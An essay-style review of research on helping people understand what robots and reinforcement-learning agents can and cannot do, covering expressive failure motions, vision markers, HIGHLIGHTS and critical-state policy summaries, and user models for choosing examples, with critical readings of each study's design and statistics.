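The sum covers the elbow, shoulder and base, and d measures how badly two movements match. When the robot can't lift a cup, its elbow rises as its hand should have. When it can't push a shelf, its elbow, shoulder and base all move forward as its hand should have, and the robot seems to put its weight behind the push. People can recognise forward movement, even though few know where a robot's elbow should be at the end of a push.

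The choice of d also matters, because an attempt has to be large enough to notice. The researchers compared the squared distance between the two movements, their dot product, and a generalised dot product that gives more weight to direction:

score = (length of the part's movement) × (length of the hand's missing movement) × (cos θ)ᵏ

Here θ is the angle between the two movements, and k = 1 gives the ordinary dot product. (The exponent has to be odd, since an even one would reward moving in exactly the wrong direction.) Suppose that the hand should have risen 5 cm and that the elbow can move in one of three ways:

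| Elbow movement | Squared distance (lower is better) | Dot product (higher is better) | Score with k = 3 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cm, straight up | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 cm, 20° off vertical | 56 | 56 | 50 |
| 20 cm, 50° off vertical | 296 | 64 | 27 |

The squared distance favours the smallest movement, because it penalises the elbow for going further than the hand would have gone. The dot product favours the largest, even though much of that movement is sideways. With k = 3, the best movement is both easy to see and roughly upward. Similarly, the simulated robot barely moved towards the shelf under the squared distance, and under the dot product its elbow twisted towards the centre when it tried to lift the cup.

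The hand-imitating cost function with the generalised dot product produced clear attempts for three more tasks: opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle and pushing a shelf sideways. Planning took about half a second when the robot's base stayed still and a few seconds when it moved, so a robot could plan an attempt after getting stuck.

### What people understood from the attempts

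Two preliminary studies, each with 60 people recruited online, determined how the robot should perform the motion. Participants knew the robot's goal and the reason for its failure, and rated how well each version expressed them. In the timing study, the robot made its attempt at a fast, moderate or slow speed and always returned at a moderate one. The fast attempt came first in 58% of rankings. In the repetition study, participants found both the goal and the cause clearer when the robot made the attempt three times instead of once. Because participants already knew the goal and the cause, these results don't show that speed or repetition would help anyone work them out.

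The main study tested this with 120 new participants, who each watched a video of one of the five tasks. Half saw the attempt, and the other half saw the robot repeatedly reach the failure point, back off and return, with the same timing and number of repetitions as the attempt. Both groups described the goal and the cause in their own words, then rated and ranked the possible answers they were given.

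Of those who saw the attempt, 95% ranked the correct goal first out of four, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failure. The gain was largest for the two pushing tasks. A hand that closes around a cup already suggests lifting, whereas a hand that touches a shelf could be doing many things. The comparison may have exaggerated the gain, because a robot that repeatedly touches a shelf and withdraws looks as if it is knocking, which was one of the wrong answers for both pushing tasks.

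The cause was harder to recognise. People ranked five options, including a mechanical or software failure, not knowing how to do the task, and waiting for permission. The average rank of the correct cause was 3.02 when people saw the repeated failure, no better than the 3 expected by chance, and 1.98 when they saw the attempt. The attempt helped a great deal, but many people were still unsure. Another option, that the robot was not strong enough, was also reasonable. If everyone had ranked that option and the correct cause in the top two places, with each coming first equally often, the correct cause would have had an average rank of 1.5.

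Afterwards, participants saw the other version and rated the two robots side by side. They found the robot that made attempts more trustworthy and a better teammate, and they were more willing to help it and to collaborate with it in future (p < 0.0001 for each). Both robots had failed at the same task and neither was more capable, so the higher trust is not evidence of appropriate trust, although it is reasonable to prefer a colleague whose difficulties are easy to see. The statements about clarity also named the true goal and cause, so participants' ratings may partly reflect which video better fitted an explanation they had just read.

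Kwon and colleagues hoped that understanding a failure would help people judge what the robot could do in other tasks, but they asked only about the task in the video. This matters because the attempt looks the same whether the cup is very heavy or the arm is weak. If the cup is very heavy, the robot can probably still clear the rest of the table, but if the arm is weak, it may not be able to lift any of the cups. A fuller test would be to show people the attempt and then ask them which other objects the robot could lift.

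The method also covers only failures in which the robot's hand can't move where the task requires. It can't express a failure to grasp or see an object. The robot must also have already identified that it is stuck, where its hand would have gone and what is stopping it. A robot about to drop a vase because it misjudged its grip has no failure point from which to plan an attempt. Words could cover more kinds of failure, but the study didn't compare the attempts with spoken or written explanations.

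### Other signs of limited ability

More general signals of doubt are easier to produce. *Expressive Robot Motion Timing* (2018) found that pausing made a robot seem less competent, while moving faster made almost no difference. In *Employing Laban Shape for Generating Emotionally and Functionally Expressive Trajectories in Robotic Manipulators* (2025), Bangalore Raghu, Lohrmann and colleagues designed hesitant movements to signal that a robot might fail, in which an arm repeatedly backed up as it moved between three points. People rated the arm as less competent when it hesitated than when it made a "shy" movement, which was the same as one of the hesitant movements but without the retreats. But the arm wasn't doing a task, so the ratings reflect a general impression. Someone who sees a robot hesitate over a cup may also trust it less with jobs it does well. The robot may not even be at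 its limit, because a robot can be physically able to do something and still be unsure about what it sees, as Bector, Yeoh and colleagues note in *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026).

Ordinary failures also change what people believe a robot can do. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* by asking 326 people to bet $2 either on a robot arm putting a plastic bottle in the bin or on a coin toss. Participants bet before and after watching a video of the robot. The researchers combined each bet with the participant's confidence to give a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

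The average score fell by 3.4 points after a video in which the robot failed to open its gripper and pushed the bottle, and by 2.5 after one in which it froze. When the robot threw away a stapler instead of the bottle, the score fell by only 0.7. When it threw away a reusable thermos, the score hardly changed, and 42% of the people who saw this thought the robot had succeeded. The evidence that the type of failure matters is weak (p = 0.034, or 0.068 after correction for multiple tests). A person controlled the robot in every video to stage the outcome. There was therefore no true success rate to compare the bets with, so the study can show how people's beliefs changed but not whether they became more accurate.

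Still, the thermos result suggests that people may overlook a failure when the robot moves smoothly. One participant who had seen the stapler thrown away believed in the robot's abilities but was not sure it would pick up the right item. That distinction is sensible but difficult to convey through arm movement.

### Marking what a robot can see

People can also misjudge what is in a robot's view. Humans can see across more than 180 degrees horizontally, while the camera of Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, covers 54.4 degrees. In an earlier study, participants expected a robot that was busy at the middle of a table to pass a cup from the far end, although the cup was out of its view. For *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2026), Wang, Phatak and colleagues designed four markers to correct this assumption. Participants saw them through a headset that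 overlays virtual objects on the real scene:

- Deeper eye sockets make it look as if the edges of the sockets block the robot's view to the sides. The researchers moved the virtual eyeball back until lines from its centre to the two edges of the socket formed an angle of 54.4 degrees. This places the centre almost as deep as the socket is wide.
- Blocks beside the eyes cover the directions that the camera can't see.
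- Panels from the eyes to the table extend the same boundary into the workspace.
- Blocks on the table mark the edges of the robot's view where the objects are.

The experiment had 41 participants, aged 18 to 30, all from the researchers' university. They assembled a toy aeroplane using parts and tools on a table in front of Pepper. In each of four conditions, they guessed whether the robot could see one particular object. If they thought it could, they asked the robot to hand the object over. Otherwise, they said they would get it themselves. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were right. The first three conditions were no marker, the deeper sockets, and the blocks beside the eyes, in varying order. The fourth was either the panels or the blocks on the table, which came last because they gave away the field of view.

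| Marker | Correct guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 41 (66%) | 9.6 seconds |
| Deeper eye sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) | 11.0 seconds |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) | 9.5 seconds |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 17 of 21 (81%) | 6.6 seconds |
| Blocks on the table | 19 of 20 (95%) | 11.4 seconds |

The researchers compared accuracy in each condition with the 50% expected from guessing, which is too low a standard. Two of the four objects were always in the robot's view, one was always out of it, and one was in view half the time. Someone who assumed that Pepper could see everything would be right 62.5% of the time on average. Accuracy without a marker was 66%, close to this figure, which fits the idea that people assume robots have human eyesight. Accuracy was clearly above 62.5% only with the deeper sockets and the blocks on the table. The numbers are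 also small enough that three more correct guesses would have brought the panels level with the blocks on the table.

The socket result is perhaps the more useful one, because a manufacturer could build the sockets into a robot and nobody would need a headset. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sockets worked well because people could compare them to their own eyes. The blocks beside the eyes helped little, probably because people still had to work out where on the table the robot's view ended.

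The main drawback of the blocks on the table was that people took almost five seconds longer with them than with the panels. Some people were also puzzled at first about how the blocks related to the robot's eyes. There was no good evidence that people were faster or slower with either marker than with no marker. Ratings of mental effort were low in all conditions, between 20 and 25 out of 100, and didn't clearly differ between them.

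The panels caused a more worrying problem. The headset showed them as semi-transparent, and the four people who guessed wrong took them for beams coming from the robot's eyes. They concluded that the robot could see only the objects covered by the panels, which is the reverse of what the panels were meant to show. They were also very confident, averaging 6.5 out of 7, compared with 5.3 to 5.6 for wrong guesses with the sockets, with the blocks beside the eyes or without a marker. A headset that can hide real objects completely might prevent the mistake, but the researchers haven't tested this.

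Unlike the attempt, these markers show what a robot can do as well as what it can't. The test included objects of both kinds, so it penalised people for asking too little of the robot as well as too much. But participants could see the marker blocks on the table each time they guessed, which practically gave them the answer. The study didn't check whether they could still judge the robot's view after the blocks were removed. Pepper may also be able to see objects outside its current view by turning its head.

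A camera's field of view is one of the easier limits to mark because it has a sharp edge and the manufacturer knows the angle. The markers show only the horizontal limit of Pepper's view. Its vertical view is also limited, to 44.6 degrees, which would matter if the objects were on several shelves. Other limits on vision have no clear boundary to mark. The delivery robot that can't pick out dark clothing at dusk may hit a person who is directly in its camera's view.

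## Summaries built from the moments when the choice of action matters

The markers for Pepper's field of view depend on an angle that the manufacturer knows, but nobody has a list of limits to mark for a robot trained by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. The resulting policy is usually a neural network, with far too many possible inputs to check one by one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 54 works that produce policies in an understandable form, such as a decision tree or an equation, and 34 that build a readable imitation of an unreadable policy. In 2018, two groups instead left the policy as it was and showed people a few selected moments of it in action.

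Both groups selected the moments when the choice of action matters most. Amir and Amir (2018, *HIGHLIGHTS*) give the example of a car deciding where to turn. A car that misses a turn in a city can often take the next street just as well, but one that misses a motorway exit may lose a lot of time. A clip of the car approaching its exit therefore shows more about its abilities than an hour of it sitting in traffic.

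### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm scores each state by the difference between the best and worst Q-values available there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A high score means the robot estimates that a wrong action would greatly reduce its future reward. Earlier researchers had used this score to decide when one program should advise another that was still learning.

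In the experiments, the algorithm ran 50 simulated games and kept a running list of the five most important states. Once the list was full, a new state replaced the lowest-scoring one if it scored higher. After adding a state, the algorithm ignored the next 50 steps so that the list didn't fill with views of the same event. A single frame is hard to interpret, so the algorithm saved a 40-step clip for each state on the list, including ten steps after the important moment. Because the list is updated during the games, there is no need to store whole games.

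The most important states in a task may be similar. A summary of a delivery robot might consist of five narrow escapes at the same junction. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV deals with this by comparing each new state with the most similar one already on the list, and replacing that one only if the new state scores higher. Suppose the list holds a junction scene scoring 90 and a scene on some steps scoring 40, and a second junction scene scores 80. The basic algorithm would replace the steps scene with it, while the variant would compare it with the first junction scene and leave it out.

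### Critical states

The second group, Huang and colleagues in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, wanted to help people decide whether to use a robot at all and, if so, when to take over from it. They gave two definitions of a critical state. The first uses only the policy:

H(π(· | s)) < t

H is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in state s. The entropy is zero if the robot always takes the same action and highest if it is equally likely to take every action. A state is critical if the entropy is below a threshold t, so the robot is much more likely to take one or a few actions than the others.

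This definition works only if the robot is decisive for a good reason. Ordinary reinforcement learning may produce a policy that always drifts left on an empty pavement, although drifting right would be just as good. The entropy is then low everywhere and every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues avoided this with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward at each step:

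R + α × H(π(· | s))

The weight α sets how much the bonus counts. A robot trained this way acts randomly where its choice makes little difference, and decisively where a wrong action would lose more reward than the bonus adds.

The second definition uses Q-values and compares the best action with the average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

This is the reward the robot would expect to lose by picking its next action at random. The researchers found this definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can earn the randomness bonus without acting randomly. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands at a certain limit, a policy can vary its commands above the limit and still steer the same way.

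*CARL* (2025), which deals with agents based on language models, treats high rather than low entropy as the sign of a critical state, because several actions look plausible and the choice is hard. The two views are compatible if the systems were trained differently. A robot rewarded for randomness varies its actions when the choice makes little difference, but one without that reward may do so because it is unsure. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that situations in which a program is indecisive could show its limitations, but a low-entropy rule would leave those situations out.

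### Where the scores agree and disagree

Suppose that the delivery robot has four actions. In the first situation it is halfway across a road with a van close by, and only speeding up will get it clear. In the second it is on a canal path, where any action is fine except turning into the water. The Q-values are invented:

| Situation | Speed up | Keep going | Stop | Turn | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
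|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van approaching | −10 | −90 | −110 | −90 | 100 | 65 |
| Canal path | −10 | −12 | −14 | −110 | 100 | 26.5 |

With a threshold of 50, both scores pick out the van, but only best minus worst picks out the canal. Entropy agrees with best minus average here. In the standard form of maximum-entropy training, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/α). With α = 10, the robot speeds up in front of the van more than 99.9% of the time, so the entropy is about 0.007. On the canal path, it speeds up, keeps going or stops with probabilities of about 40%, 33% and 27%, and the entropy is 1.09, not far below the maximum of 1.39.

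Which score is better depends on what the viewer wants to know. Best minus worst would fill a summary with canal paths, even though the robot is very unlikely to turn into the water. But someone who has never seen the robot near water may want to know that it stays out.

Using the worst action's Q-value causes another problem when a robot has many actions to choose from. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, applied HIGHLIGHTS-DIV to neural networks that played a version of Pac-Man with nine actions, some of which did the same thing. Two of their three programs clearly neglected certain actions, so the Q-values for those actions rested on little experience and could be arbitrarily low. So they used the second-best Q-value instead of the worst, which gives scores of 80 for the van and 2 for the canal. But if stopping were as safe as speeding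 up, the van would score 0, even though the other two actions would still lead to a collision.

### Choosing the better player

Amir and Amir tested their summaries with three programs that played Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets in a maze while chased by ghosts. The programs had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two programs side by side, with the scores hidden, and chose one to play for them. They earned 10 cents for each correct choice.

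In the first experiment, 40 people made these choices with three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, clips from random points in the games, and the first few clips of play. The odds of choosing the better program were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the first clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The first clips were misleading when people compared the best program with the worst, because the best program took more risks early on and some participants thought it would soon be caught.

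The advantage over random clips was significant only when people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game programs. In a second experiment with 48 people, it held for all three pairs. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV helped further with the hardest pair, the 200-game and 400-game programs, making the odds of a correct choice about four times as high as with the basic version. Participants often explained that they had seen the weaker program get eaten, so the result for this pair may have depended largely on whether the summary included that one clip.

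A few well-chosen clips can therefore help people rank two players. Amir and Amir did not test whether people can also predict what a player will do, and they leave that to future work.

People also had a poor sense of how much they had learned. In the first experiment, people were more accurate on the middle pair with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, but no more confident. On the same task in the second experiment, they were again more accurate overall, with no difference in confidence.

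### Adding other explanations to the clips

A clip shows what a program did but not why, so Huber and colleagues tried adding saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a decision. The 133 participants watched either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips or clips of typical play, with or without the maps. They described each program's strategy and identified the objects most important to its decisions, then chose between programs as in the earlier study.

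The choice of clips mattered more than the maps. Huber and colleagues report that people who saw important moments were better at picking out the objects and more satisfied with what they had seen. When no maps were shown, they were also better at choosing the stronger program. The maps made no significant difference, although there were hints that they helped people describe a strategy in their own words. One participant wondered whether it was better for a program to look all over the board or to concentrate on a small area, which can't be determined from a saliency map.

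In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tried a more direct explanation. Reward decomposition splits each Q-value into the parts expected from each kind of reward, such as rewards for driving fast and for staying in the right-hand lane. Participants saw these parts as bars beside a still image and judged which rewards the program valued more. This was a judgment about its objective, whereas the earlier summaries had mainly served to compare ability.

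The bars helped in both tasks, a driving simulation with 127 people and Pac-Man with 159. Without the bars, HIGHLIGHTS clips beat clips of typical play in Pac-Man but not in the driving task. When people had the bars, it made no significant overall difference whether the images showed important or typical moments.

This result is weaker evidence against HIGHLIGHTS than it seems, because the bars almost showed people the answer. People could tell whether a driver preferred speed or the right-hand lane by seeing which bar was longer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well, and suggest that the driving simulation allowed too little variety of behaviour for the choice of moments to matter. The bars would probably have helped less in a test of whether the driver could avoid a crash.

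A more recent comparison supports the use of clips, though it didn't include HIGHLIGHTS. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained Pac-Man programs with four different goals, one of which was to lose a life as quickly as possible. They gave 100 people four kinds of explanation and asked which goal each program had:

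| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the program in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Guessing would give 25%, so people learned nothing useful from the saliency maps. Confidence again did not reliably indicate accuracy. More confident answers were more often right with the video but more often wrong with the description of the next action.

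HIGHLIGHTS has also become a standard baseline for methods that contrast two robots and for the written summaries in *From Actions to Words* (2025).

### Deciding when to take over

Huang and colleagues were interested in a harder decision than which program is better. Someone supervising a robot has to decide, in each dangerous situation, whether to step in. Their argument for critical states divides the situations that the robot may meet into three cases:

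- If the person doesn't consider the situation critical, any action will do and there is no need to take over.
- If both the person and the robot consider it critical, the person has already seen what the robot does in such situations and approved of it, and can leave it alone.
- If the person considers it critical but the robot doesn't, the person should take over at once.

Without the examples, the person could not tell the second case from the third.

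To find out how people respond to mistakes in the examples, the researchers first made up five sets of critical states for the video game Pong. One set was correct, one left out a danger, one showed the program moving the wrong way, and two included a harmless moment that the program supposedly treated as critical. The researchers divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups each saw a different set, and the sixth read only that the program won 95% of its games. Everyone then said whether they would take control in each of six situations. Only two of these were truly critical, with the ball close to the program's paddle.

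The wrong action had by far the strongest effect. Compared with people who saw the correct set, those who saw the wrong action trusted the program less, were less willing to use it, and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control more often, even in a situation that was only slightly critical. A missing danger or a false alarm did not significantly lower any of these ratings. In the two critical situations, people who saw either of these errors tended to take over more than those who saw the correct set, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.11).

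The main study used the trained policies of the better and worse simulated drivers described earlier. For each driver, the researchers recorded 10,000 time steps and kept the 10% with the highest best-minus-average scores. They sorted these into ten groups of similar states and showed the most critical state from each. Sixty people saw both drivers in these critical states, in random states, or in a one-minute video of normal driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take over in nine situations, seven of them critical.

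People who saw the critical states were significantly more likely to take over from the worse driver than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups made this distinction. Trust ratings showed a similar trend, but the differences between the drivers were not statistically significant.

This is the best evidence that critical states lead to more appropriate trust, but the reported test combines all seven critical situations. The worse driver was known to fail in at least two that the better one could handle, and the test doesn't show whether people took over more in those situations specifically or became more wary of that driver everywhere. Seeing the critical states also made people less likely to take over from either driver than seeing the random states or the video did. Taking over less is useful when the driver can handle the situation but dangerous when it can't.

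It is also unclear how people recognized the worse driver. Two of its critical states were false alarms, and its examples showed simpler traffic on average. False alarms had hardly affected trust in the Pong study, where each person saw only one set of examples. In the driving study everyone saw both drivers, which may have made the odd examples easier to spot. Huang and colleagues leave open whether to trust a robot that performs well but has critical states that make no sense. They suspect that such a robot will fail in situations unlike those in its training.

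### Dangers the robot does not recognise

Both methods calculate importance from the robot's own policy or Q-values. When the delivery robot approaches someone in dark clothing at dusk, its camera doesn't detect the person, so the robot sees an empty pavement. It might give its four actions Q-values of −10, −12, −12 and −14. The best-minus-worst score is 4 and the best-minus-average score is 2, so neither method would show the scene. If the robot could see the person, continuing forward might be worth −110, and the scene would rank near the top.

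Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak program might not recognise the states that people consider important. This may have happened in their own study, where participants clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips only for the best of the three Pac-Man programs. One explanation they offer is that the less trained programs had less accurate Q-values, so the algorithm chose worse clips for them. If so, the summaries are least reliable for weak programs, which are the ones people most need to be warned about.

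Huang and colleagues reply that a person can learn from what the examples leave out. Their third case, the one in which a mistake could kill someone, is an imagined self-driving car that rates stopping for red lights and for pedestrians on a crossing as critical. A passenger notices that none of the examples shows a pedestrian crossing anywhere else, and is ready to take control if that happens.

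The Pong study tested this reply under easy conditions. The game is simple, the participants had just been asked which situations were critical, and there were only two kinds of danger to remember. People who saw a set that left out one danger trusted the program about as much as people who saw the complete set. The researchers suggest that they assumed the program could also handle the missing danger. These participants' weak tendency to take over more often is hard to interpret, because the analysis covers both the missing danger and the one that the program had handled correctly. With about 12 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But the reply holds only if people reliably notice the gap, and there is no sign that they did.

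In the second case, almost half of those who saw only correct behaviour took over even though nothing was missing. Participants also did not clearly step in where something was missing.

The gap is even harder to notice in real summaries. When a danger is absent from ten pictures, the viewer can't tell whether the robot doesn't recognise it, it never came up in the recorded drives, or a similar but more critical state took its place. Picking the top 10% also produces ten examples for every robot, however little it has learned, and HIGHLIGHTS always produces five clips. Amir and Amir suspect that people feel confident after a short summary because they don't know what it has left out.

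Huang and colleagues recognise that their method demands a lot of users, who have to know the task well and guess correctly which other states the robot considers critical. They suggest modelling how people make these guesses and then adding examples to correct them. A proposal along these lines in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* criticises both 2018 scores for ignoring what the viewer already believes, and uses Bayesian inference to choose the examples. That could avoid showing clips of what the viewer already expects, but a model of the viewer can't reveal a danger that is missing from the robot's own estimates.

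### Looking for danger from outside the robot

The most direct remedy is to get the importance score from somewhere else. Amir and Amir proposed combining the scores of several programs, so that one might detect a danger that another had missed. This would not help if all of them had learned from the same data or used the same camera. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a language model to identify the critical states in a record of a robot's movements and assess whether the robot acted correctly in them. These judgements are meant to improve the robot's training, but they could also help to choose clips for people.

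Some newer scores still use the robot's own estimates. In *Know your Trajectory*, Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025) ranked whole trajectories, recorded throughout a program's training, by their average best-minus-worst score. In a simulated Moon landing, the five top-ranked trajectories all ran until the time limit of 1,000 steps. A long flight in which any slip would be disastrous gets a high average, whether or not the craft lands. When the score was multiplied by the program's estimate of how close it was to its goal, the top-ranked trajectories were successful landings, averaging 319 steps.

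That makes it easier to find a program's best work, which was the aim. But it could make the summary worse for someone deciding whether to trust the program, because it favours moments when the program predicts success. Amir and Amir compared their summaries to the videos that sports scouts use to assess players, but noted that such videos tend to show only successes and that theirs should include failures too. In their second experiment, many people used a clip of a program being eaten to identify the weaker player.

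A more promising approach tests where small errors really cause failure. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, train a second program to make a robot arm fail by slightly altering its movements. The score for a state is

C(s) = max F(s, a + δ) − F(s, a)

where a is the action that a human expert demonstrated, δ is any alteration within a small limit, and F is a learned estimate that rises with the risk of failure. The score is high if a small error could turn a likely success into a likely failure. Because F comes from attempts that in fact succeeded or failed, it can register a danger that the robot's own policy doesn't account for, as long as the danger comes up during these attempts.

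The researchers compared this score with the best-minus-average score in a simulated task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail. The new score was highest just before the grasp, when the gripper has to line up with the handle. The best-minus-average score missed this phase and was highest during contact with objects. One reason is that it averages over every possible action, including wild movements the robot would never make, while the new score accounts for only small errors.

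They then trained robots to pay more attention to high-scoring states. Across four simulated tasks, the average success rate was 48.5% with ordinary training, 46.0% with the best-minus-average score and 61.5% with the new score. On a real arm, success rose from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging a roll of tape on a hook, with 25 attempts each. To learn the scores, the real arm first had to make 50 attempts at stacking and 150 at hanging while the second program tried to spoil them. Causing failures on purpose is acceptable with cubes and tape, but for a car in traffic it would have to be done in a simulator.

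These experiments show that the new score finds moments that matter for training a robot. Ciftci and colleagues didn't use it to choose clips for people, who may need an explanation along with the clip. For example, a gripper lining up with a hammer looks uneventful, and viewers may see nothing worth remembering if they don't know that a small error there would make the hammer fall.

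## Whether people infer goals or copy actions

A clip is useful only if viewers draw the right conclusion from it. HIGHLIGHTS and the critical-state method choose clips by a rule of thumb, without assuming anything about what viewers will conclude. In their driving study, Huang and colleagues assumed that people roughly infer the reward function, but some participants' mistakes looked more like copying actions.

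Lage and colleagues compared these two accounts directly in 2019. One of their simulated learners uses IRL. The other uses imitation learning, which predicts actions by their similarity to actions already seen, without inferring a reward. The problem of choosing a summary is the same for both:

choose k state-action pairs T to maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

M is the user model, and π̂(T, M) is the policy that a user who fits this model would reconstruct from the summary T. ρ measures how similar that policy is to the robot's real policy, π*. Changing M can completely change which examples are worth showing.

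### A learner that infers the reward

For the IRL learner, Lage and colleagues adapted an algorithm that Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had designed for teaching programs. It relies on the behaviour equivalence class, the set of all reward functions under which the behaviour shown is optimal. For a set of demonstrations D, the class is

BEC(D) = {θ : θ · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every (s, a) in D and every available action b}

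Cakmak and Lopes used these inequalities, where μ(s, a) is again the expected feature totals. Weights of zero satisfy all of them, so the learner has to ignore that solution. Brown and Niekum stop shrinking the weight space once the class for the demonstrations is the same as the class for the whole policy, because any weights still in that class would produce the robot's behaviour.

Suppose the delivery robot loses 1 point per second and p points for each close pass. Its choices on the two streets described earlier show that p is between 5 and 12. On a third street it gives up 8 seconds to avoid one pass, so p is at least 8. If these three are the only streets in town, the policy's behaviour equivalence class runs from 8 to 12. Every penalty in that range leads to the same routes, so the learner doesn't need to know that the real one is 10. The street that showed only that p is at least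 5 is now redundant.

The algorithm removes redundant inequalities like this one. It then repeatedly picks the demonstration that accounts for the most remaining inequalities, until none are left. In Brown and Niekum's tests on 20 random maps, this took about 17 state-action pairs on average, and the learner then chose wrongly in 0.7% of states. The older method stopped after 5 to 8 pairs, and the learner chose wrongly in 19% to 31% of states. One reason is that the older method can stop too early when two actions are equally good. Showing both actions turns two inequalities into an equation, whose solutions have no volume, so the method stops as if there were nothing left to teach.

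Lage and colleagues needed summaries of a fixed length, so they stopped the algorithm when the summary reached that length, or added random demonstrations if the algorithm finished early.

### A learner that copies

The imitation learner treats states as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar states. The summary labels some states with actions, and the labels spread along the links, so each unseen state in effect gets an average of the other states' labels, weighted by similarity. Lage and colleagues took the idea from exemplar theory, a psychological account of how people classify things. To build a summary, their program repeatedly adds the state that would leave the learner with the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

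The two learners can disagree about a state after seeing the same summary. Suppose the summary shows the delivery robot turning off a busy street with three close passes to take a detour that adds 15 seconds. It also shows the robot staying on a quiet street with one close pass, where a detour would add 12 seconds. The unseen state is another busy street with three close passes, but here the detour goes over a level crossing and adds 60 seconds.

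The IRL learner infers from the summary that p is between 5 and 12. Three passes would lose the robot at most 36 points, which is less than the detour would, so the learner predicts that the robot will go straight on. Suppose the imitation learner compares streets mainly by how crowded they are, and gives the new street a similarity of 0.9 to the busy one and 0.3 to the quiet one. The score for turning off is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75, which is above one half, so the imitation learner predicts a detour.

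The IRL learner is right here, but it needs the travel time of each route, which the imitation learner does not. The imitation learner would also have been right if it had given enough weight to the length of the detour, so its predictions depend heavily on which features it compares.

### What the wrong assumption costs a simulated learner

Lage and colleagues tried both learners with both kinds of summary in three simulated tasks:

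- In the gridworld, a program moves around a 9-by-9 map where each of five tile colours has its own reward, from −100 to 100.
- In a small version of Pac-Man, it has to reach a food pellet with walls on three sides while a ghost chases it.
- In the HIV simulator, it reads six measurements from a patient and decides whether to give each of two drugs.

The experiments measured how often the learner predicted the right action in states outside the summary, and how much reward its reconstructed policy would lose. With matching summaries, the IRL learner was more accurate in the gridworld and the imitation learner was more accurate in the other two tasks. In the gridworld, the imitation learner could see the colours of neighbouring tiles but not where a distant reward lay.

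A summary chosen for the other learner usually made the reconstruction much worse, with two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the IRL learner did about as well with the imitation summary as with its own. In the HIV simulator, the imitation learner predicted actions poorly from one type of IRL summary, but its reconstructed policy lost little reward. Its mistakes must mostly have been in states where the choice of drug made little difference.

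With the gridworld summaries that the researchers later showed to people, the IRL learner's accuracy fell sharply, from 91% to 20%, when it got a summary optimised for a different learner. An accuracy of 20% is no better than guessing. Some loss is expected, because a summary optimised for one learner should suit that learner best. The researchers also selected each learner's settings by how well it did with its own summary, which favours matching pairs.

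### The study with people

The researchers then recruited 147 people online and showed each one a summary from either the gridworld or the HIV simulator. Some summaries were chosen for the imitation learner and others for the IRL learner. The gridworld summary was a map with the program's actions marked on 24 tiles. The HIV summary was a set of 12 bar charts of a patient's measurements, each with the chosen treatment above it. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements. Participants predicted the program's action in nine new states, then explained in writing how they had decided.

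The table compares their accuracy with that of the simulated learners, given the same summaries. Guessing would give 25% in the HIV task and 20% in the gridworld.

| Task and summary | Imitation learner, all unseen states | IRL learner, all unseen states | Imitation learner, nine test states | IRL learner, nine test states | People, nine test states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, imitation summary | 89% | 44% | 67% | 33% | 45% |
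| HIV, IRL summary | 76% | 91% | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Gridworld, imitation summary | 63% | 20% | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Gridworld, IRL summary | 24% | 91% | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV task, 78% of participants described some form of copying. One wrote, "I tried to match the blood test to the examples." Only one person described what the treatments were meant to achieve. People also did better with the imitation summary (p < 0.001), as the matching account predicts, but only by about one correct answer out of nine.

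The choice of test questions probably enlarged this difference. Lage and colleagues selected states in which each simulated learner did well with its own summary and badly with the other. When the imitation learner had the IRL summary instead of its own, it lost 13 percentage points across all unseen HIV states but 34 on the nine test states. People who copy actions might lose less on an ordinary set of questions.

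A simpler possible explanation for the benefit is that the imitation summary gave people more distinct charts to compare. It showed 12 separate states, while the IRL summary showed four stretches of treatment with three steps each, and successive steps may look alike. The study didn't include a group that saw 12 random charts, which would have helped to separate the effect of variety from the effect of the user model.

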